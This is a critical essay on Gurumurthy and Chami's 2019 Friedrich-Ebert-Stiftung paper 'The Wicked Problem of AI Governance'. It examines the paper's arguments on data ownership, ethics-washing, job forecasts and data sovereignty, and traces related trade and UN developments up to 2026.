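# Gurumurthy and Chami's "The Wicked Problem of AI Governance": a Global South critique

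## The paper and the debate it entered in 2019

*The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* is a policy paper that Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami published in October 2019. AI governance means the laws, technical standards, institutions and voluntary promises that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. By 2019, the number of guidelines and reports on the subject was growing fast. Most came from rich countries, and privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs were among their main concerns. Gurumurthy and Chami, who work for an Indian NGO, thought this literature had left out the economics. They argued that developing countries have little chance of catching up while a few companies hold the data that gives AI its value.

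The publisher's catalogue lists *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* as a 25-page work, the second in a series on artificial intelligence in India. The argument takes up thirteen pages, and the rest are endnotes and bibliography. Gurumurthy and Chami ran no survey or experiment. The paper is an essay interpreting what UN agencies, governments, companies and campaigners had published, so its quality depends largely on how well they read those sources.

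The India office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) commissioned "The Wicked Problem of AI Governance". Germany's main parties each have a foundation close to them that does civic education and research and keeps offices abroad. FES is close to the Social Democrats. Its *About us* page gives 1925 as the founding year, which makes it the oldest of these foundations, and mentions its ties to trade unions and its offices in more than 100 countries. The Nazis banned FES in 1933 and it started again in 1947, according to *Creating Social Justice* (2017), a short profile on a German information portal.

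That background shows in the preface, where two FES staff members, Patrick Ruether and Mandvi Kulshreshtha, worry about a country that must find work for a young and growing population just as machines reduce the need for labour. They ask whether investors, big technology firms, users or everybody will benefit from AI. They also write that AI, like any technology, is "neither good nor bad" and that the outcome depends on the rules. Gurumurthy and Chami, whom they hired to write the paper, are more critical, and write on the first page after the preface that under present economic arrangements the pursuit of profit is part of what AI is.

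Gurumurthy and Chami work for IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru that dates from 2000. Gurumurthy co-founded it and is its executive director, and Chami is deputy director. The organisation has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets it take part in some UN proceedings, and its *ITfC Leadership Team* page lists Gurumurthy as a member of a UN working group on data governance. On its *About Us* page, IT for Change argues that most mainstream thinking on technology and development is either utopian about technology or "market-fundamentalist", and often both, and has become an excuse for handing social systems to corporations. Readers should know that Gurumurthy and Chami are advocates with a settled position, writing for a sponsor with a similar one, though this doesn't determine whether they are right.

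### The wave of principles

Gurumurthy and Chami begin with the rush to profit from AI. Forecasters expected AI to add 13 to 15 trillion US dollars to world economic activity by 2030, and between 2016 and 2018 more than 20 countries set up committees or task forces to plan for their share. Ethics principles, which list values that AI should respect, appeared alongside these plans. Typical lines from the lists of Microsoft, Google and IBM include "AI systems should treat all people fairly" and "AI should be socially beneficial".

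There were soon so many lists of principles that researchers began to catalogue them. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard told the Berkman Klein Center (2020), the university's internet research centre, that in early 2018 a new set seemed to appear "every other day". In June 2019 Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) released a draft chart comparing them, and Gurumurthy and Chami rely on this chart for their figure of "over 32 sets". The finished study, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), compared 36 documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Four concern the system itself, which should be safe, fair and explainable and should protect privacy. The other four concern the people around it: who is responsible for its mistakes, whether a human stays in control, how the professionals who build it should conduct themselves, and which human values it should serve.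 None of the eight headings mentions data ownership.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), working in Zurich, made a larger count. They found 84 documents, 88% of them issued after 2016. Transparency appears in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and solidarity in six. The researchers also filed mentions of equality, access and distribution under justice, so one cannot conclude from the count that nobody had thought about who gets what. Still, the documents clearly emphasize transparency and justice over solidarity. They were also concentrated geographically, with 20 produced in the United States and 14 in the United Kingdom. India had one, a discussion paper from the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own.

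Governments joined the debate in 2019. In May the OECD, a group of 36 mostly rich states, adopted a recommendation on AI, which Gurumurthy and Chami cite for its call for "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, recorded that six non-members also endorsed the OECD principles: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June the G20 countries, including China and Russia, agreed on an expressly non-binding set of principles derived from the OECD's. Latin American governments could therefore endorse principles issued by a body they did not belong to. Daly and colleagues saw the problem and asked whether "might is right" would decide whose ethics governed AI for the whole world. Gurumurthy and Chami share this worry about who writes the rules, but their main concern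 is who owns the assets.

The European Union had its own text, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. Gurumurthy and Chami treat it rather kindly, as a sign that Europe wanted human oversight and accountability. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, was harsher. His job was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. By his account, which Green (2021) relays in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" took the red lines out. If this one participant's account is accurate, the paper gives the guidelines more credit than they deserved.

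The debate was less developed in the global South, where Gurumurthy and Chami live. They report that only 40% of countries in Asia and Africa had privacy and data protection laws, which are the usual starting point for action against a discriminatory algorithm. They also report that most research on such algorithms came from the global North.

### Ethics-washing

Companies published lists of principles, and Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and Axon, a maker of police equipment, also set up ethics teams or advisory boards. Critics soon accused companies of ethics-washing, which Green defines as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of 21 guidelines, described how a company that publishes principles suggests to legislators that it can govern itself and that no law is needed.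 Ben Wagner, a researcher in Vienna, had warned that ethics was becoming the "easy" or "soft" option. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes his warning in its case against leaving human rights to self-regulation.

Some of the evidence is good. Green cites an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley whose researchers routinely heard people at ethics events describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. Green adds that company ethics boards had no power to veto a project. Gurumurthy and Chami make a similar point about Microsoft, which had announced that it turned down some business on its ethics board's advice. The company never published which uses the board had vetoed, so outsiders could not check the claim.

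Their main example is Google. In 2018 journalists revealed that the company was helping the US Department of Defense build software to analyse drone footage, through Project Maven. After employees protested, Google withdrew and adopted a charter promising not to build technology whose purpose contravenes human rights. Gurumurthy and Chami write that "despite this" Google "went on to initiate" Project Dragonfly, a search app for China that would filter websites and blacklist certain queries as the Chinese government required. This order is wrong, because press reports in 2018 dated the start of Dragonfly to 2017, before the charter existed. The example still shows that Google was working on censorship software around the time it was promising to respect human rights, but not that it made the promise and then ignored it. Green gives a better example of that, since Google was aggressively seeking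 new defence contracts several years after it left Maven and wrote the charter.

The complaint about ethics-washing has persisted. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for cases where ethics serves as a reputational asset and does not bind anyone. Bietti (2022), however, objects in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* to critics who dismiss moral philosophy itself because companies have misused the word "ethics".

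Gurumurthy and Chami treat all this as a preliminary. By the time they wrote, distrust of self-regulation was almost respectable even in the United States. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation whose two founders came from Google and Microsoft, had called for sector-by-sector state regulation in December 2018, and a bill on algorithmic accountability reached the US Senate in April 2019. Gurumurthy and Chami welcome these moves but say they miss something, because the same few firms would still own the data even if every ethics board had a veto and every biased algorithm were illegal.

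### The paper's vocabulary

A platform company runs the digital system through which other people trade, work or communicate, and it collects the data their activity produces. The paper's examples are Amazon, Alibaba and Uber. Uber has data on every trip its drivers make and can learn from all of them at once, while a driver sees only their own. Gurumurthy and Chami call the valuable knowledge that a firm extracts in this way "intelligence capital". They extend the point to older businesses that want to work like platforms, such as the agricultural giants Bayer and ChemChina.

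A cross-border data flow occurs when, for example, the records of a taxi ride in Bengaluru end up on a server in California. Trade negotiators are debating whether governments may restrict such flows. Gurumurthy and Chami say the United States and its allies have pressed for data to move freely.

Much of this data concerns people, and privacy law covers it at least in principle. Non-personal data identifies nobody, and the paper's best example of it is soil readings. A large agricultural company that gathers soil and weather data through sensors, drones and cameras may learn more about a district's farmland than its farmers know, and can use that knowledge in the markets where the farmers buy seed and fertiliser. Laws based on privacy and consent don't cover this because no one's privacy has suffered, yet in Gurumurthy and Chami's view the farmers have lost some control over their living.

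"Neoliberal" is the term most likely to put readers off, since writers often use it for any economic policy they dislike. Gurumurthy and Chami use it to describe a world economy in which private profit comes first and large firms set the terms, which is close to what their organisation elsewhere calls market fundamentalism. They also use it for remedies that leave individuals to cope on their own, such as telling a worker whose job is at risk to learn new skills. They call measures such as a law against discriminatory hiring software "liberalist" instead, because these change institutions but leave the distribution of wealth alone.

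This rests on a distinction between two kinds of injustice. Misrecognition is being treated as of lesser worth, as when a risk-scoring program in a criminal court penalises members of a racial minority more heavily than others. Maldistribution is getting an unfair share of resources, as in the farmers' case. The distinction is associated with the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose work is not in the paper's bibliography. It is still important to the argument, because a remedy for misrecognition can succeed completely and leave maldistribution unchanged. For example, an algorithm that offers every small farmer the same bad price, whatever their caste or sex, is unbiased but still leaves them with an unfair share.

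### The thesis

Gurumurthy and Chami argue that AI has become an essential ingredient of economic power in a world economy that was already unfair to developing countries, and that it drives a platform-based order that makes the unfairness worse. In their view, the mainstream debate hardly mentions this. At best it proposes institutional remedies for misrecognition, and at worst it passes the burden to individuals. It leaves out "equality of autonomy", an idea they take from the economist Amartya Sen, which concerns how the ability and means to choose one's course of life are distributed across society. They examine this omission in human rights, work, democracy and military AI, and then propose putting control over data at the centre of AI governance.

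A shorter version, *Radicalising the AI governance agenda*, also came out in 2019, in Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), a yearly collection of reports on technology and rights. Its first footnote cites the FES paper as its source. It has no separate part on weapons, and it calls the remaining gaps "blind spots". The tone is sharper, with talk of "data imperialism" and of the "rapacious greed" of multinational technology firms. Readers who want the argument quickly may prefer it, though the examples are in the long version.

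### Why "wicked"

The title borrows a term from planning theory. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, introduced it to a wide readership in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973). A "wicked" problem, such as poverty or street crime, is one that is hard to define. A tame problem, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, may be very hard to solve, but everyone agrees on what it is and can tell when somebody has solved it. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. Such problems have no definitive statement and no point at which the work is finished. Answers to them can be better or worse, but not true or false, and every attempt has consequences that one cannot undo. Each wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another, and the explanation one picks largely determines the remedy one will look for.

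Gurumurthy and Chami do not cite Rittel and Webber, who described ten properties of wicked problems. The phrase "wicked problem" appears in the title and again in the last sentence, where it refers to development rather than AI governance. Two of the ten properties fit the paper's case so well that it is a pity Gurumurthy and Chami did not use them. One is that a wicked problem can be a symptom of another problem. If AI governance is a symptom of unequal development, then treating it alone will disappoint. The other is that the way people explain a wicked problem determines how they try to solve it. A debate that attributes the harm to biased data will look for better data, and Gurumurthy and Chami criticize the mainstream for exactly this.

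The rest of the theory suits their argument less. Rittel and Webber held that a society with many competing values has "no objective definition of equity". Gurumurthy and Chami define equity as equality of autonomy, and they have a firm view of what the problem is and who is causing it. They may also have been wise to make little use of the concept. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* traces it to an outdated pessimism about what social science can do and complains that it has obscured solutions. Other writers still find it useful for AI. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* applies all ten properties of wicked problems to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that would match or surpass people across many fields. Gurumurthy and Chami see the difficulty as a more familiar one about who owns what.

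## The diagnosis: what the mainstream debate leaves out

Gurumurthy and Chami argue that the mainstream debate leaves out the question of ownership in four fields: human rights, work, the public sphere and weapons. They accept that the debate in each field addresses real harms.

### The same gap in four fields

The human rights debate is mostly about privacy and discrimination. Campaigners ask whether a hiring program marks women down, or whether someone refused a loan can find out why, and they propose audits, better data and stronger laws. Gurumurthy and Chami call remedies for bias necessary but insufficient. Such remedies are necessary because a biased risk score that keeps a defendant in jail does harm no matter who owns the software, but they do not address maldistribution.

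The debate about work usually focuses on how many jobs machines will take and how to retrain the people who lose them. Retraining does not change who owns the data that work produces. An Uber driver who becomes a programmer may be better off, but the remaining drivers still supply data to a system someone else owns.

The mainstream debate about the public sphere, where citizens get their news and argue about politics, covers false stories, hate speech and feeds that show people what they already believe. The common remedies, moderation and fact-checking, deal with the content but leave in place a business model that makes money by holding people's attention and recording what they do.

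On weapons, the debate is about whether a machine may choose and kill a target without a human decision. Banning such machines would not change which states and companies have the technology, or stop firms like Google from selling the same skills to advertisers and armies. This is the least convincing of the four cases, because most people who object to these machines would object just as much if their ownership were more equal.

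Their picture of the mainstream is also a little unfair. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, a very mainstream document that they cite, includes a discussion of market concentration. It mentions that Google took almost a third of the world's digital advertising revenue, that Amazon used its market power to enforce its pricing policies on books, and that Safaricom, the Kenyan company behind the M-Pesa payment system, resisted the entry of competitors. The Bank's remedy was to let innovative firms enter markets and compete on equal terms. It did not treat control over data as something a poor country might need to develop, so the gap Gurumurthy and Chami describe is real, but narrower than they suggest.

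### From data to intelligence capital

One argument connects the four fields. A platform company turns its users' data into intelligence capital, for instance by working out which goods a neighbourhood will want next month. This improves the service, which attracts more users, who produce more data. The company doesn't share the data, so a rival that starts later lacks the users and records to build anything as good. If a whole country is in this position, its people buy, sell and work on terms that a foreign firm sets, and they have fewer real choices about how to live.

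Hardly anyone would dispute the early steps of the argument. The weak step is the claim that latecomers cannot catch up. In 2016 the World Bank thought that many advantages from size or from moving first might be temporary because internet markets change so fast, though it said it was too early to tell.

China is the obvious test of Gurumurthy and Chami's argument. In January 2019, nine months before the paper came out, the investor Kai-Fu Lee said on American television that Chinese AI had become almost as good as Silicon Valley's within about five years. Lee had funded 50 AI start-ups and had a strong interest in promoting them, but he was right that a latecomer had caught up. The programme, CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, attributed this to the amount of data that China collects, on the principle that more data makes better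 AI. The case supports Gurumurthy and Chami on the value of data but contradicts them on latecomers.

Gurumurthy and Chami could reply that China had a billion phone users at home and kept several American platforms out, which Peru or Kenya cannot copy. That is a good reply, but it changes the claim to one that small latecomers cannot catch up, and data may not be their only problem. China also attracted half of the world's AI capital in 2017, according to CBS News.

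The last step, from foreign ownership to shrinking choice, also has a gap, because a dominant domestic firm can narrow people's choices too, as the Safaricom case suggests. Moving the data from California to Nairobi or Mumbai would change who profits, but it would not necessarily give a driver or shopkeeper more say.

### The farming example

Soil data is the argument's strongest example. Suppose 10,000 small farmers work in one district. Each knows their own fields well and their neighbours' fields slightly. An agribusiness company has soil and weather readings for every field. Before planting, the company knows that the eastern half is short of potassium, that the west will probably be dry, and roughly how much seed and fertiliser the whole district will need.

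The company also sells seed and fertiliser. It can raise the price of potassium in the east, where it knows farmers will have to buy, or promote the one drought-resistant variety it has patented. It can offer credit to farmers whose land looks promising and refuse the rest. A farmer who thinks the price is too high has no comparable information to bargain with.

In some countries, privacy law might cover a reading from a named farmer's plot, because the reading could reveal something about that farmer's income. But the company collecting the readings can delete every name and still use the data to work out where to raise its prices.

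Giving each farmer ownership of their own readings wouldn't help much either. One field's readings are worth almost nothing to the company, which can do without any particular farmer. The value lies in the whole set, so Gurumurthy and Chami want communities and states, not only individuals, to hold rights over data.

In a more hopeful version of the example, farmers learn from the same readings that they can use less fertiliser, and they save money. Much depends on how many firms have the data. If five competing suppliers know about the potassium shortage, all five will ship potassium to the east and the price may fall. The harm therefore comes from exclusive control of the data combined with power in the market where the farmers buy, not from collecting soil data as such. Gurumurthy and Chami hold a similar view, but it implies that competition law could prevent some of the harm they want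 data rights to address. Their example is hypothetical, and they did not measure prices in any real district.

### Equality of autonomy

In the bad version, the farmers lose money and control over how they farm. Equality of autonomy is meant to capture both losses. A farmer can earn slightly more yet have less autonomy if they must now buy one company's seed on that company's credit.

Gurumurthy and Chami call the phrase "Senian", and the idea is close to Amartya Sen's. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Sen argued that income and happiness are poor measures of equality because people need different things to live equally well. A person who cannot walk, for example, needs more money than others to get around. He proposed looking instead at "basic capabilities", or what people are able to do. The wording probably comes from others, since Sen's usual term is capability, and British researchers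 applying his approach were developing survey measures of "inequality of autonomy" by 2012. Sen also held that equal capability was only one of several demands of justice, so the paper's standard simplifies his view.

The standard is a good one for this subject, but it does not always count against the platforms. Many people take platform work because they can choose their hours, as even critics grant. *Towards Regenerative AI*, by Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya, reports that participants at a conference IT for Change held in Bengaluru in 2025 recognised the value of flexibility, particularly to women with care responsibilities, but added that companies use it to justify unpaid waiting time and unstable incomes. A woman who can now earn money between school runs has gained a choice, even if an algorithm sets her pay. One would have to ask people whether platforms add or remove more choices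 in a given country, and Gurumurthy and Chami did not run such a survey.

### Two job forecasts

Gurumurthy and Chami report that AI will displace over 40% of workers worldwide within 15 to 25 years, and over two-thirds in developing countries. These figures are alarming, but Gurumurthy and Chami misinterpret both.

Their endnote for the 40% cites a short news item by Reisinger (2019), *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*. The expert is again Kai-Fu Lee, in the same television interview. Lee said that AI would "displace about 40 percent of the jobs in the world" in 15 years. When the interviewer repeated this back to him, he corrected himself: "I would say displaceable." A displaceable job is one that a machine could do, whether or not the worker loses it. Reisinger left out the correction and wrote that robots will replace 40% of jobs, and Gurumurthy and Chami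 changed "about 40" to "over 40". Their range of years comes from Lee's remark that the change was coming faster than earlier ones, "whether it is 15 or 25 years". Lee gave no method for these estimates, and he had a new book on the subject.

The two-thirds figure is better sourced, but the paper misuses it more. The World Bank did estimate that two-thirds of all jobs in the developing world were susceptible to automation, but only "from a technological standpoint". The caption that gives this estimate adds that lower wages and slower adoption moderate the effect, and the chart beneath it shows estimates for each country with and without an allowance for adoption delays. The Bank explained that firms gain little from replacing cheap labour with expensive machines, and that only about a third of urban jobs in a sample of developing countries used any digital technology. It expected disruption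 to reach poorer countries later than rich ones.

Gurumurthy and Chami turned the Bank's two-thirds figure, an estimate of what was technically possible, into a forecast of job losses. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, repeated the figure in *Jobs and Automation* (2017) but immediately added that the situation was "not necessarily dire", for the reasons the Bank had given.

The mistake is strange because the Bank's report had better evidence for Gurumurthy and Chami's argument two pages earlier. Labour's share of national income had fallen quite sharply in many developing countries, and inequality had risen more where that share had fallen more. The share of middle-skilled jobs was shrinking in most developing countries with detailed data, and in poor countries such jobs are often among the better paid. These trends concern who gains from technology, which is the paper's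 real subject. But the Bank warned in an endnote that technology may explain the fall in routine workers' share of income better than the fall in labour's share as a whole.

The Bank wrote that computers might soon do translation, insurance underwriting and medical diagnosis as well as people, which now looks far-sighted. Its reasons for expecting a delay look weaker, at least for office work. A factory that wants to replace workers must buy machines, but a company can rent a language model by the month and use it on computers it already has. The Bank was already worried about call centres, which had given jobs to many low- and middle-skilled workers. If large job losses come to developing countries, they will probably start with this kind of work rather than farming or construction.

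The participants in Bengaluru talked less about how many jobs would disappear than about what the remaining ones are like. They described drivers who lose their accounts because of an algorithm's decision, badly paid workers who label data or view violent material so that AI systems can learn to filter it, and graduates of AI training schemes who cannot find suitable jobs because local firms do not need their skills. The last example supports Gurumurthy and Chami's scepticism about retraining. But the participants mostly share Gurumurthy and Chami's outlook, and Shobhit S. and colleagues do not estimate how many workers are in these situations. Their accounts cannot confirm the paper's forecasts, and the 15-year period Lee named does not end until 2034.

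### Data or compute

Gurumurthy and Chami call the trade rules on data flows the "primary deterrent" to development through AI. But a small African state that banned all data exports would still need chips, reliable electricity, money and engineers before it could make much use of the soil readings and taxi records it kept.

This was easier to overlook in 2019, when many AI systems did one narrow job, such as recognising faces or predicting demand, and the firm with the most examples tended to win. The large language models that have dominated since ChatGPT learn mainly from text, much of which anyone can collect from the public internet. Most countries lack the compute to train on it, so a ban on data exports would accomplish little in the case of these models.

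In some ways the problem with data has reversed. Participants in Bengaluru complained that the material available for training is overwhelmingly Western and that oral and local knowledge hardly appears in it. A language with few written texts online is at a disadvantage because too little of its data has gone into the models. This doesn't refute the older complaint, since taxi records and folk songs are different kinds of data, but it means that keeping data at home can ease one problem and worsen the other.

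Downloadable models weaken the argument further. Developers of many capable models, several of them Chinese, publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them. A university in Dhaka can use the result of an enormous amount of data processing that it could never have paid for. This is intelligence capital that its owner has given away, and Gurumurthy and Chami's account doesn't allow for it. But a downloaded model contains no data on last week's soil moisture in one district of Karnataka, the university needs compute to run it, and its developers may stop publishing new versions at any time.

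The "primary deterrent" claim is therefore wrong for general-purpose models, but it may be right for some specialised ones. In farming, transport or health, where the useful records are local and one firm holds them, access to data can still determine who builds the better system.

### IT for Change in 2026

IT for Change itself has moved in this direction. *Towards Regenerative AI*, published in February 2026, came out of the Bengaluru conference, held under the auspices of IT for Change and FES. More than sixty people attended, including Mandvi Kulshreshtha, who co-wrote the preface to the 2019 paper. The document may not reflect Gurumurthy and Chami's latest opinion. Gurumurthy reviewed it and co-wrote the introduction, while Chami helped design the conference and took notes. The rest of the document summarizes what came up, and the listed participants did not necessarily agree with all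 of it.

The introduction still puts data first when it lists what a few companies control, followed by compute, cloud platforms and the means of developing models. But the chapter based on the discussions puts compute first and describes its extreme concentration as a "defining feature" of AI today. As evidence, Shobhit S. and colleagues mention that the market value of the chipmaker NVIDIA exceeds the GDP of many countries. This compares a company's price with a country's annual income, so it gives only an impression of size. They provide no figures for developing countries' share of the world's compute, investment or skilled labour.

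The participants said these countries were held back by limited access to compute, fragile energy systems and tight public budgets. They did not include data. They also cited trade agreements, partly because these can stop a government from demanding that foreign firms share technology, but nobody called them the primary obstacle. One participant, Balaji Parthasarathy, of a technology institute in Bengaluru, went further and attacked the slogan that data is the new oil. He argued that it leads people to collect data indiscriminately and governments to build industrial policy around data centres and chip factories, which need a lot of capital and few workers.

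The idea of sovereignty has changed with the diagnosis. Participants were unimpressed by "Indic" AI models, which have Indian training data or an Indian brand but often run on American companies' cloud services. They also worried that governments would replace a foreign monopoly with a domestic one. They concluded that sovereignty should rest on "productive capacity", meaning the ability of local firms, cooperatives and public bodies to build things. They wanted governments to buy locally made AI, subsidise green data centres and give tax credits for open-source work. Their stated aim was to take part in making AI, not to shield local firms from world markets.

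This is one part of what the document calls a "New Deal for the AI Economy". The other parts concern decent work, respect for different kinds of knowledge, and the environment. The environmental part is in tension with the demand for capacity, because a country that wants its own compute needs data centres, and participants objected to the land, water and electricity that large ones use. They preferred smaller models for specific tasks, and in some cases no AI at all. That would reduce the need for compute but leave the most powerful general models to the companies that already have them.

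## The proposals and what has become of them

IT for Change's 2026 programme is largely about building things, whereas in 2019 Gurumurthy and Chami put more weight on legal rights. They wanted states to have sovereignty over data, a binding global agreement to recognise that sovereignty, public data pools and AI systems in each country, and tighter control of transnational technology firms. The four proposals take up less than three pages and include no costs, dates or draft legal text. The endnotes also show that several of the ideas came from other people, so it is hard to credit the paper with any particular law, even one that closely resembles its proposals.

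### Data sovereignty

Gurumurthy and Chami start from the UN General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which gives states a "right and duty" to make national development policies. They argue that in an economy that runs on AI, no state can do this without control over the data that firms collect from its citizens and on its territory. A government with that control could decide sector by sector which data may leave the country. For example, it might let hotel bookings cross the border freely but keep soil readings at home.

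The shorter version in GISWatch names the tools as data localisation (a legal duty to store or process data in its country of origin) and limits on cross-border data transfers. Without them, a government could order a taxi platform to share its trip records with local firms, but the order would be hard to enforce if the records were stored in California.

The legal foundation is weak because the Declaration is not a treaty, the United States voted against it, and it doesn't mention data. States also don't need a new sovereign right to regulate data. In April 2018, for example, India's central bank used ordinary banking powers to order payment companies to store their Indian payment records in India. States can lose this freedom through commitments in trade agreements, so Gurumurthy and Chami were right to worry about trade talks.

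### Trade rules on data and source code

In January 2019 a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members announced talks on electronic commerce. The United States wanted the rules that Gurumurthy and Chami feared, which would keep data moving across borders, limit localisation and stop governments from demanding source code. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for them. Gao writes in *The Joint Statement on E-commerce* that it did so "ostensibly", and only partly, to protect "the right to regulate in the public interest".

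Grieger (2024) recounts in *WTO agreement on electronic commerce* that the negotiators dropped all three subjects. The text that 82 members settled in July 2024 covers matters such as electronic signatures, invoices, spam and consumer protection. CCIA, a lobby for technology firms, disliked even this text and complained in *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024) that an exception for privacy would let countries restrict data flows.

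Developing countries therefore kept their freedom at the WTO, but mainly because the United States changed its position. It explained the change in terms of regulating the digital economy and dealing with anticompetitive behaviour, without accepting that a country has a sovereign right to its data.

WTO members could not reach consensus on adding the agreement to the organisation's rules, so 67 of them went ahead with interim arrangements in March 2026. Under the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), the agreement enters into force once 45 of the 67 have accepted it. Switzerland, one of the 67, is holding a public consultation until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

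The dispute does not divide rich countries from poor ones. Benin, Burkina Faso and Laos are among the 67. India and Pakistan questioned the legal basis of the arrangements in July 2026, though Pakistan reportedly had no problem with the substance, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States sided with them and insisted that the deal was not a WTO agreement. In October, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to keep the official record of who has joined, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

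A second WTO disagreement is about customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films. From 1998 members promised not to charge them. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that members could not enforce this moratorium through WTO dispute settlement and had to keep renewing it. Renewal became harder as digital trade grew, because several developing countries thought they were giving up tariff revenue and freedom to set policy. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal.

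It expired in March 2026 during a conference in Yaoundé, though India and South Africa had softened their positions by then. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two more years, while the United States wanted nearly five. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the USTR blamed Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a deal among 164 members. Türkiye said in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council still made no decision in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

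The expiry does little for data sovereignty. A government may now tax the film, if it can find a workable way to do so, but it has no more control than before over where the viewer's records go. No WTO member charged such duties during the moratorium, and Jose thinks few are likely to start soon. Since May, a coalition of 23 members has promised not to charge each other these duties.

Pressure over data flows returned in bilateral deals. On 26 October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States and committed to data transfers "across trusted borders" and not to discriminate against American digital services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Cambodia and, more tentatively, Thailand also promised not to discriminate against American providers or impose digital services taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's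 *Trump Pushes for a US-Led Digital Economy That’s Free of Tariffs* (2025). Indonesia had agreed in July 2025 to give companies certainty about moving personal data to the United States.

This supports Gurumurthy and Chami's claim that rich countries use trade policy to keep data moving. The WTO agreement leaves Malaysia free to restrict data flows, and Malaysia gave up some of that freedom in a deal with the United States that also set the tariffs on Malaysian goods. But Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam had already accepted rules on data flows in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that doesn't include the United States. Some governments in the global South evidently think such rules are worth having.

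India's position is unsettled. In February 2026 it agreed to work towards digital trade rules with the United States. The US Supreme Court has since ruled President Trump's sweeping global tariffs illegal, but the administration found other ways to pursue the same aims (The Star, *Trump's new US tariff wall shakes up winners, losers lineup*, 2026). On 25 November the administration imposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including India (Winarto, *FACTBOX-Status of Asian Nations' Trade Talks with Trump*, 2026). India thus has a strong reason to make concessions, and it could make them on data rules.

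At home, India has already retreated from general data localisation. A 2018 draft law would have required companies to keep a copy of personal data in the country, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets data leave for any country that the government has not restricted. The central bank's localisation rule for payment data remains, and rules issued in 2025 allow the government to require the most important companies to keep certain data in India.

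There is no evidence that the paper affected any of these decisions. The Indian government's position had some influence on the paper, since Gurumurthy and Chami took the description of data as "a new form of wealth" from a June 2019 news report on that position.

### A binding global framework

Gurumurthy and Chami's second proposal would turn data sovereignty into international law. They want a binding agreement on data and AI that starts with a "rule of origin". In trade, rules of origin determine which country a product comes from, and so which tariff applies. A rule of origin for data would recognise a state's rights in the data firms collect within its jurisdiction, including data about its citizens.

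It can be hard to decide which country has a claim to data. Data from a taxi ride in Bengaluru originates in India, but a video call between Nairobi and Mumbai originates in two countries. India and the United Arab Emirates could both claim the data an Indian nurse produces while working in Dubai, because it is produced on Emirati territory and describes an Indian citizen. A language model trained on text from a hundred countries is harder still, because nobody can trace one of its answers to one country's contribution. Gurumurthy and Chami want the framework to balance the rights of the people described in the data, the investors, the affected communities and the public, but they don't explain whose rights would take priority when these conflict.

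The UN has produced something much milder than the paper's proposals. The Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024, is a political commitment, not a treaty. It describes cross-border data flows as a driver of the digital economy, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's emphasis. In August 2025 the General Assembly followed up by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss AI governance. Neither can give orders to states or companies. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi is also voluntary. It favours wider access to AI resources but gives no country a claim to its own data.

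The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The treaty does not cover who owns data or profits from it, so Gurumurthy and Chami could fairly call it another remedy for misrecognition that does not address maldistribution.

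The Compact created a working group on data governance under the UN's science and technology commission, and this is the one part of the Compact that could advance their view. The group's subjects include sharing the benefits of data, but it can only make recommendations. Gurumurthy's membership shows that she has a voice in this field, but not that the 2019 paper put the subject on the agenda.

### Data pools and the Indian committee

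Gurumurthy and Chami's third and most detailed proposal is for governments to build pools of machine-readable data from public bodies and private companies. Companies in sectors such as transport and health would have to contribute. A firm whose market share passed a set level might also have to open its data to competitors, especially start-ups. The paper takes this idea from a 2018 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge. Data trusts, which manage data on behalf of others, would run the pools alongside data marketplaces.

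They add two sensible safeguards. The first is that governments should be careful about selling access to the pools, since small firms could not outbid multinationals. The second is that the central government's executive should not control everything. City governments and bodies such as women's development agencies should be able to run their own systems, and contracts with private suppliers should keep the data and the resulting AI in public hands.

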